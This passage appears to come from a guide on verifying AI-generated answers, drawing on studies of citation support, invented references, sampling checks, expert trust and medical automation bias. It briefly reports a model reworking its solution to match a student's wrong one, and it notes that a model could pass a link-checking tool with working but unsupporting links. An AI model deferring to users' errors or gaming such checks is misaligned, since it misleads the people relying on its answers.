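Oumi carried out its study at the request of the New York Times. It ran Google searches on questions from SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 short factual questions with known answers, and saved each overview with the text it cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the overview contained the right answer, and HallOumi++, a model it built for this purpose, to check whether the cited text supported each claim. It ran the test in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model generated the overviews, and again in early 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

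According to press reports, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Webb's post adds that only 39% of the later overviews were both correct and fully supported, and that the cited text supported 67% of individual claims. It also compares the two versions on the 158 searches for which Oumi had reliable data both times. On those searches, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight overviews that could easily be due to chance. The share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, a difference of about 30 overviews that is much harder to explain by chance.

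A Google spokesperson told Ortiz that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that one AI was grading another, and that the questions do not reflect what people search for.

Wrong reference answers could make the overviews look less accurate than they are. But Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a smaller version that Google has fact-checked, so the effect is probably modest. Webb also reports that a person checked the verdicts of HallOumi, an AI judge, on 25 correct overviews and found error rates of 0% and about 3%. The sample is small, and Oumi sells tools for building such models, so an outside check would be more convincing.

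The objection about the questions is stronger. According to Ortiz, SimpleQA's creators kept only questions that caused an older OpenAI model to make something up. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz the objection was "somewhat valid".

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 real trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews, which a program split into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, compared with 33% in Oumi's study. For 4.1% of the claims, the pages contradicted the claim or each other, and for 7.0% they did not address it.

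Some of the gap between 33% and 11% probably comes from the questions, as Google would expect, but some must also come from the method. Oumi compared each claim only with the short passage that Google's link pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page did not count, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Their study also relied on an AI judge, which matched the final human verdict on 98 of 100 claims. However, they could not read social media pages such as YouTube videos, which the overviews often cite, so some of the 7.0% may have had support there.

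These results don't give an accuracy figure for ordinary searches. Xu and colleagues measured whether cited pages supported the claims, not whether the claims were true, and the 91% applies only to SimpleQA questions. For the librarian's handout, "about nine in ten on a set of difficult trivia questions" would be a fair summary.

### How often cited pages support AI research reports

Research agents are AI systems that search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. These reports give a checker much more to do than AI Overviews, which are short. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents, using 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. A program matched each sentence of a report with its citation, fetched the cited page and ran the tests of existence, relevance and support described earlier. An AI judge decided the results of the relevance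 and support tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score for factual support. GPT-5.4 had the best links but much weaker support:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links seemed fine when opened, but more than half of its citations did not support the claims they were attached to. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sites cited in AI Overviews had little to do with whether they supported the claims.

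Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research the agent could do. They set a maximum number of tool calls, each of which is typically a web search or a page visit, and measured the share of citations that supported their claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

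The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant, so the extra searching did not lead the agents to worse pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble keeping track of which fact came from which page.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured mistakes within AI-Q, an Nvidia research system that divides work among several AI agents. Mistakes appeared in 3.8% of the passages an agent picked out from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote when summarising all the pages from a search together. Many of these mistakes were faulty or missing citations rather than invented claims. Of the errors that AI-Q's main agent added to the final report, only about 31% had no basis in anything it had read. So when a cited page does not support a claim, it is worth looking for support elsewhere before deleting the claim.

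### Weak points in the method

The figures from Onweller and colleagues depend heavily on the AI judge. The researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report how often it was wrong. AI judges in other studies vary widely in reliability. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which agreed with human reviewers on only 76% of 50 sentences, although it had to choose among six labels, which is harder than answering yes or no.

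The judge may also have seen too little of each page. For the relevance test, the program cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a cut for the test of factual support. If they made the same cut there, a claim supported only near the end of a long page would have counted as unsupported, and the true figures would be higher.

Two of the scoring rules tended to lower scores. A claim failed if the judge was uncertain, even when nothing on the page contradicted it. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence that had no citation of its own, so a writer who meant to cite only the last sentence would lose marks for the others.

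Each model was probably tested on only 30 of the 130 questions, because the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 16.7% or 93.3%. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little. The gap between 76.8% and 47.7% is harder to dismiss, because the same judge and rules applied to both models. The drop between 2 and 150 tool calls is also large, but its exact size is uncertain because Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each figure.

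### References that do not exist

Sometimes the checker can't open the cited page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied whether such pages had disappeared or had never existed. They tested each web address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive held a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

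Across ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, between 5% and 18% of cited web addresses did not work, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest share of addresses that had probably never existed, at 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research agent had only 3.5%, although 10.1% of its links were dead, because most of those pages had once been real. For four other OpenAI models, all the dead links were apparently invented.

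Rao and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that block automated visitors. But the archive is incomplete, and a real page that was never saved there would be counted as invented. If an address is missing from the archive, that is strong reason to suspect it was invented, but not proof. Searching for the title in quotation marks is a sensible next step, since the page may have moved.

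They also built a tool, urlhealth, that lets a model run the same test on its own links and replace the bad ones before it answers. They tried it with three models on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results exclude the 10% to 20% of links that the tool could not classify, often because of paywalls or blocking. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. That would add one or two percentage points of dead links, so the remaining rate is low but probably not below 1%. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but often proposed the same invented addresses again despite the results. Because the tool tests only whether a page exists, a model can pass by replacing an invented address with a working one whose page doesn't support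 the claim.

### A court case with invented citations

Legal citations are among the easiest references to check, but lawyers still file invented ones. The June 2026 *Sanctions Order* from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes a case in which both sides did so. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. In late 2025, the judge could not find six of the cases cited in the briefs, four from the city's lawyers and two from his lawyers.

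The lawyers who wrote the briefs admitted using AI without checking the results. The city's lead lawyer said the research software she used was built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm's policy required her to verify the software's output. She stressed that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were not real. The judge found this irrelevant and quoted another court, which had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck".

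She had to pay $3,500 and her opponent $2,500, and the court barred both from appearing before it for two years. The two local lawyers who had signed the briefs without checking the citations paid $1,000 each and had to leave the case. The court also cancelled the trial date.

A lookup would have taken a few minutes. One of the invented citations was "Miller v. City of Greenville, 243 So. 2d 81". The numbers refer to volume 243 of the *Southern Reporter*, second series, page 81. A lawyer can enter them in CourtListener, an online database of court decisions. If the case is invented, the search will find nothing or a case with a different name. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a tool that lets software look up every citation in a block of text, using a database of about 18 million citations.

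However, the lookup also raises false alarms. Three of the six invented citations had only a court file number and a number from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a reviewer tested a tool that uses CourtListener. The tool flagged the reviewer's made-up cases, but it gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also rejected some real cases because their names contained abbreviations. For citations like these, a lawyer needs to search Westlaw or the court's own files. Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends trying several search terms, including the case name, because real citations often contain small typing errors.

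Confirming that a cited case exists is only part of the check. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a Delaware brief from January 2026 that cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. When the other side pointed this out, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A citation lookup would have passed both versions, so somebody had to read the decisions to find the problem.

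### How many claims to check

A long report may contain hundreds of claims, too many to check one by one, but a random sample can show roughly how common errors are. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of the claims are wrong, it takes 59 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

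Checkers can also use the formula in reverse. Suppose they have checked *n* claims and found no errors. The highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore below about 3/*n*:

| Checks without an error | Error rate is below about |
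|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures assume a very large number of claims. A short report needs fewer checks. If it has 100 claims and five are wrong, 45 random checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

The number of checks usually matters more than the percentage of claims checked. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) teaches students to check every reference that a chatbot gives from memory, but only a 25% sample of the facts that specialised tools extract from papers. Checking references more thoroughly makes sense because invented references are common and extraction errors are rarer. But 25% of 40 facts is only ten checks, and even if those find no errors, as many as nine of the 40 facts could plausibly be wrong. With 1,200 facts, the same rule requires 300 checks, and if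 those find no errors, probably no more than about 1% of the facts are wrong.

The sample has to be random, because people tend to choose claims that are easy to look up. A checker can number the claims and use a spreadsheet to pick from them at random. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If she notices only half of them, 59 checks have a 78% chance of exposing a 5% error rate instead of 95%, and a clean result puts the rate below about 10% instead of 5%.

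Sampling is the wrong method for claims that could do serious harm. Suppose an AI writes a patient guide with 200 claims, one of which is the maximum dose of a drug. A random sample of 59 claims will include the dose only 30% of the time. If all 59 checks find no errors, the checker can be fairly confident that few of the 200 claims are wrong, but she still knows almost nothing about the dose unless it was in the sample. In a legal brief, one invented citation is enough for a fine. If two of the brief's 40 citations are invented, a lawyer who checks ten at random will miss both 56% of the time.

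The checker verifies every claim near the top of the harm ranking made at the start of the procedure, but only a sample of the rest. If the sample contains an error, she should also check nearby claims, especially those that cite the same page, because a model that misread a page may have relied on that misreading in several claims.

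## What a checker without domain knowledge can judge

Comparing an AI answer with medical guidelines and trial reports takes expertise at several points. A person with no medical training can open the same documents as a doctor and complete every comparison without noticing that the answer is bad.

### Five barriers in one answer

Suppose a healthy 70-year-old woman in the United States, who has never had heart trouble, asks an AI what dose of aspirin she should take to prevent a heart attack. It replies: "The usual dose is 81 mg once a day. Guidelines recommend daily aspirin for people at risk of a heart attack. In trials of secondary prevention, it cut heart attacks and strokes by about a fifth." She probably shouldn't start taking aspirin, even though she can find a reputable page to support each sentence of the answer.

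To find that out, she has to know which source applies. A search turns up official recommendations from different years. Older ones favoured daily aspirin for many people at raised risk. Since 2022, the national advice has been that people aged 60 or over should not start taking it to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. The old and new recommendations are all free to read, and she can't tell from an older one that a newer one exists.

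She also has to read the source correctly. "Secondary prevention" means preventing another attack in people who have already had one, but a lay reader could take it to mean an extra precaution. Even trained readers make mistakes with terms like this. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use AI tools for their own research. One opened a paper that the tool had wrongly labelled a systematic review (a study that gathers all the research on a question). The researcher believed the label and discarded the paper.

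The reply leaves out that aspirin can cause serious bleeding. A checker who works through the answer claim by claim will miss this because there is no claim to look up. If she reads the whole leaflet, she will find bleeding in a long list of side effects, but she may not realise that it determines the right answer. A pharmacist would ask straight away about stomach ulcers and blood thinners.

Then she has to judge whether a general finding fits her case. The people in those trials had already had a heart attack or stroke. If their yearly risk of another was 8%, cutting it by a fifth would bring it to 6.4%. If her own risk is 1%, the same cut would bring it to 0.8%. Aspirin would then prevent a heart attack or stroke in two of every 1,000 people like her each year, and it might cause as many serious bleeds. Someone who knows how to weigh her age, blood pressure and medical history would have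 to estimate her risk.

Finally, she asked what dose of aspirin to take when she should first have asked whether to take it at all. The reply gives a dose without addressing that question, so someone who checks the dose will confirm 81 mg and miss the problem.

Unfamiliarity can also affect whether people check at all. One academic observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues admitted to accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects if they sounded plausible. Another met an unknown term and remarked, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". Others were stricter when they didn't know the subject. With 16 participants, the study is too small to show which reaction is more common.

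### How laypeople rate inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether laypeople can tell a good medical answer from a bad one by reading it (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025). They took 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from the health website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model from 2020 and is now many generations old. Four physicians graded whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their combined grades put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

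The study had 300 participants in three experiments. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, as they would be by tossing a coin. In the second, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

| Answer | Rated valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
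| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The doctors' answers were often hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand.

These ratings also show that a lay reading is a weak check on accuracy. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If lay readers screened all 150 AI answers at those rates, the share with low accuracy would fall only from 44% to 42% among the answers they accepted.

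An answer rated "low accuracy" isn't always wrong. An answer fell into that group if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and Shekar and colleagues found that physicians graded AI answers more harshly when they knew this. Some of the 44% may have been acceptable. Participants were also imagining themselves as patients and weren't told to look anything up, so the experiment tested how they judged the answers as readers, not what they could have found with a search.

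A current model would make far fewer errors than GPT-3, so readers would see fewer bad answers. But that is no reason to think they would be better at recognising the ones that remain.

### Failing to describe the case

A model's answer is sometimes wrong because of what the user told it, in which case checking the answer comes too late. An Oxford trial makes it possible to separate this failure from a failure to judge the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Each participant had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed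 the relevant conditions.

The trial had four arms. Participants in three of them used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

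The transcripts show where the success rate fell:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Most of the drop from about 95% to 69% probably comes from incomplete descriptions, although the models also misread some messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out needed information. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A checker who compared the model's reply with a medical website would be checking whether it fit the incomplete description rather than the full scenario.

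The further drop, from about 69% to under 35%, is a failure to judge the answer, because the right suggestion was in the conversation but the participant did not adopt it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Looking up each suggested condition and comparing its symptoms with the scenario might have helped.

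Two participants had a scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of the model's inconsistency, which is fair, since the messages were very similar. It also shows why doctors question patients, who may not know which symptoms matter, instead of relying on what they volunteer.

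The participants weren't ill, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. Newer models may also generate better questions, which would reduce the first failure but not necessarily the second. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would lead to better results for users.

### Checking an answer by reading its reasoning

A checker who can't judge a model's conclusion may try to judge the steps of its written reasoning instead. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps the model depended on.

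One study tested whether sentences in a model's reasoning depended on earlier ones, using texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for simple school mathematics problems. It deleted an earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. The study switched off the random choice of words, so only the deletion could cause a change.

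Eighty readers with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and the target depended on one of the four. Readers picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

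One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." This sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though the obvious guess is the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Without the "Hmm" remark, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

In this example, deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next, but it may have changed only the order of the steps, not the final answer. The test therefore doesn't show that the remark mattered more to the answer than the distance did. Levy and colleagues also didn't ask readers to find mistakes, so the 29% doesn't measure how well people spot errors in reasoning.

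The result means that sensible-looking reasoning is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. The steps can still be useful as an argument that a checker can assess separately. For example, a reader can multiply 3 sprints by 3 days by 60 metres and get 540. But in the aspirin case, the reasoning might include the sentence "Her age makes aspirin more worthwhile", and a reader who can't judge that sentence in an answer can't judge it in the reasoning either.

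### Hardwig's case for depending on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that laypeople have to depend on experts and that doing so is rational. Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim. A layperson may not have done the research behind it, and may be unable to do it, assess the results, or even understand them. The layperson can still have good reason to believe that the expert has done the research, and Hardwig holds that this is a good reason to believe the claim.

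Hardwig's main argument is that if beliefs held on others' authority were irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because no one can examine the evidence for more than a few of the things they believe. He considers that conclusion absurd. He adds that people who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, for example, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and diagnose herself.

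Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are good ones. He allows an important exception for signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues got a given number in it.

Hardwig's argument for relying on experts needs further support before it can be applied to AI models. His layperson has reason to believe that somebody has done the research, and Hardwig insists that a chain of authority must end with a person who has the evidence. The fluency of a model's answer doesn't show that anyone has done the research. A model that searched the web or ran a calculation has done some research, but the user still needs a reason to think that it did so properly.

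### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts at least partly "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice can have reasons for trusting one expert over another without understanding the subject. Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people able to judge the experts, including formal qualifications
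- signs of interests or bias
- the experts' past record

He intended the list for choosing between two human experts who disagree, so each kind needs testing before anyone applies it to an AI answer.

**Arguments.** A novice can't assess most of an expert's technical premises, but Goldman thinks a novice can still learn from a debate between experts. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a practised debater can produce them without knowing the subject. Language models produce them on any subject, so this kind of evidence is much weaker for an AI answer. A novice can still check the parts of the argument that need no expertise, such as a date or a sum.

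**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a novice initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the first expert is nine times as likely to make the claim if it is true. Once the expert makes it, the novice should consider it 90% likely to be true. If a follower repeats 80% of what the first expert says, whether true or false, the follower's agreement leaves that probability at 90%. If a second expert instead agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, agreement raises the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, or a probability of about 96%.

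Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Agreement between AI models is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, because the models often share errors.

**Appraisals and qualifications.** Goldman treats a qualification as agreement by established experts that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Models also pass medical exams, but those exams were designed for people, who also learn to interview patients. In the Oxford trial, models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while their users succeeded less than 20% of the time. An outside evaluation of the same model on the same kind of task would be much better evidence than an exam result.

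**Interests and bias.** Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid an expert. Developers of AI models also have commercial interests, but knowing this seldom shows whether a particular answer is skewed. A more common problem is that models tend to agree with their users. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) reports a survey of 63 computer engineering students, one of whom described a model reworking its solution to match the student's own wrong one.

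Goldman suggests that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether one happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things has earned some trust. This kind of evidence carries over best to AI models, because anyone can give a model hundreds of questions with known answers and count the errors. The record has to come from the same version of the model and from questions similar to the one being checked. It is also hard to build for medical advice, since a patient's outcome seldom shows whether the advice was good.

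### What a non-expert can still check

A non-expert can do much of the checking described in earlier sections. The woman with the aspirin question can confirm that the trials exist, search for any words the answer quotes, and look for a newer version of a guideline. The guideline search alone might protect her from outdated advice.

A checker without domain knowledge can redo the arithmetic. If an answer describes a drop from 8% to 6.4% as "a fifth", she can confirm it by dividing the 1.6-point drop by 8. If an answer gives only "a fifth", she can ask for the two percentages, which she can understand without knowing any cardiology.

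A checker without domain knowledge can also judge whether a model's answers are consistent. They can look for numbers that change between paragraphs, or describe the same case in different words to see whether the answer changes. If one person had sent both of the headache messages, the opposite replies would have been a clear reason to call a doctor. One participant in the Oxford trial seems to have held back some symptoms, then used them to test the conditions that the model suggested. Asking the question again with a hint towards the opposite answer can reveal whether the model is simply following the user. These checks don't catch an error that the model makes every time.

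People often rely on a sense that something is wrong. Of the useful comments that students gave Shoufan and Esmaeil on how they spot errors, 46% described verification, while the rest described impressions, such as an answer that was illogical or too general. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who had come across false AI output, 58% named poor quality as the main sign of it. But people can report only the errors they noticed, so a well-written error on an unfamiliar subject wouldn't appear in either survey. An uneasy feeling is therefore a good reason to check further, but not having one is little evidence that the answer is correct.

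Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents adjusted their trust to the stakes. One relied on AI for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex ones outside their own knowledge. That is a sensible rule, and the five barriers make it more precise. A checker should hand over to someone qualified when a mistake could do serious harm and any of these is true:

- She can't tell which of two conflicting sources applies.
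- The conclusion depends on a term or a comparison that she can't explain in her own words.
- The answer depends on facts about the case that she may not have known to mention.
- She can't think of anything that would make the answer wrong.

The last sign is easy to mistake for confidence. A pharmacist could list several reasons not to take aspirin daily, and someone who can't name one doesn't know enough to rule them out. When the woman asks the pharmacist, she should describe her health and ask whether she should take aspirin. If she asks only whether 81 mg is the right dose, she may again get a correct answer that doesn't tell her whether to take it.

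## Having one expert review an answer

A pharmacist can tell the woman with the aspirin question whether 81 mg is a normal dose and whether aspirin would interact with her other medicines. Her family doctor can better weigh her risk of a heart attack against her risk of bleeding. A heart surgeon has more training than either but may seldom advise healthy people on prevention. Expertise is narrow, so a checker has to choose a reviewer based on the claims in the answer rather than the reviewer's title.

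### Matching the expert to the claims

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos, describes what can happen when reviewers don't know the subject. Its 12 expert raters all had university degrees and teaching experience. One video, about the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that the cell copies its DNA in the first stage of the division, when in fact it does this before the division begins. An AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge the point.

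To avoid this, a checker can sort the claims by the knowledge they require and ask a possible reviewer which claims she deals with in her own work. The review form should also offer "I can't judge this" for every claim, because otherwise a guess looks the same as an informed verdict.

Within the right field, experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

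| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

### What to give the reviewer

The reviewer needs the original question, the facts of the case, the answer split into claims, the full text of the sources, and a rubric, which lists what to judge and how much each item counts. The facts should come from the patient or the original file, because a reviewer who sees only the AI's restatement will reason without any facts the AI left out.

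Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, gives a rubric for diagnostic cases that would adapt well. Physicians name three possible diagnoses, with findings for and against each, and earn one point for each good item. They also earn up to a point for each of three next steps. Their choice of the most likely diagnosis earns 18 points if it is the best answer and 9 if it is only reasonable, so a long list of correct details can't make up for a wrong conclusion.

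A rubric for the aspirin answer would give most of the points for whether she should start taking aspirin, and only one for the dose. A separate item would cover omissions, because they can be especially hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes.

### Doctors who saw planted errors

Even a well-chosen reviewer may accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. Researchers first studied this bias in aviation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors it can cause: acting on wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer of the aspirin answer could make both, by approving daily aspirin and by overlooking the risk of bleeding that the answer left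 out.

Qazi and colleagues tested doctors for this bias in 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half saw recommendations without errors.

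The physicians who saw planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain all of this difference. The trial compared flawed AI help with good AI help and had no group working without AI. A physician who spotted every planted error would still have had no useful advice on the three cases with errors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that US clinicians scored 75% with ordinary references and 82% to 85% with AI help. If the physicians in Pakistan would also have scored 75% alone, they would have averaged about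 80% over the six cases by ignoring the flawed advice. They actually scored 73.3%, so bad advice would explain a little over half of the unadjusted gap, and the lack of good advice would explain the rest. This estimate is rough because the 75% comes from different doctors.

The trial was also small, took place in one country and used a model from 2024. Its written cases may not reflect how doctors work with patients. It included errors in three of six cases, which is probably far more than a current model would make. A reviewer who rarely sees an error has less reason to stay alert.

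### A traffic light for doubtful answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested whether a warning would help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

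According to the trial's registration, listed under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 60% average 78%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% average 87%, so the light is orange, even though one model's rating is only 60%. A reviewer would learn more from seeing all three ratings.

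The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. The same physicians saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The light may also do worse outside the trial. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, so only two of the three ratings came from other models. The researchers also planted the errors, so the models weren't rating mistakes that a model had made. Models often make the same mistakes, so all three might be confident in one that ChatGPT made.

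### When the warning is wrong

A warning light can flag a sound answer or fail to flag a wrong one. The 7.6 points are an average, so they don't show how physicians responded in either case. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a different cue, the citations beside an AI answer. They had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answers.

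Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also gave up 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with the AI depended heavily on whether its citations seemed to support it:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one citation did |
|---|---|---|
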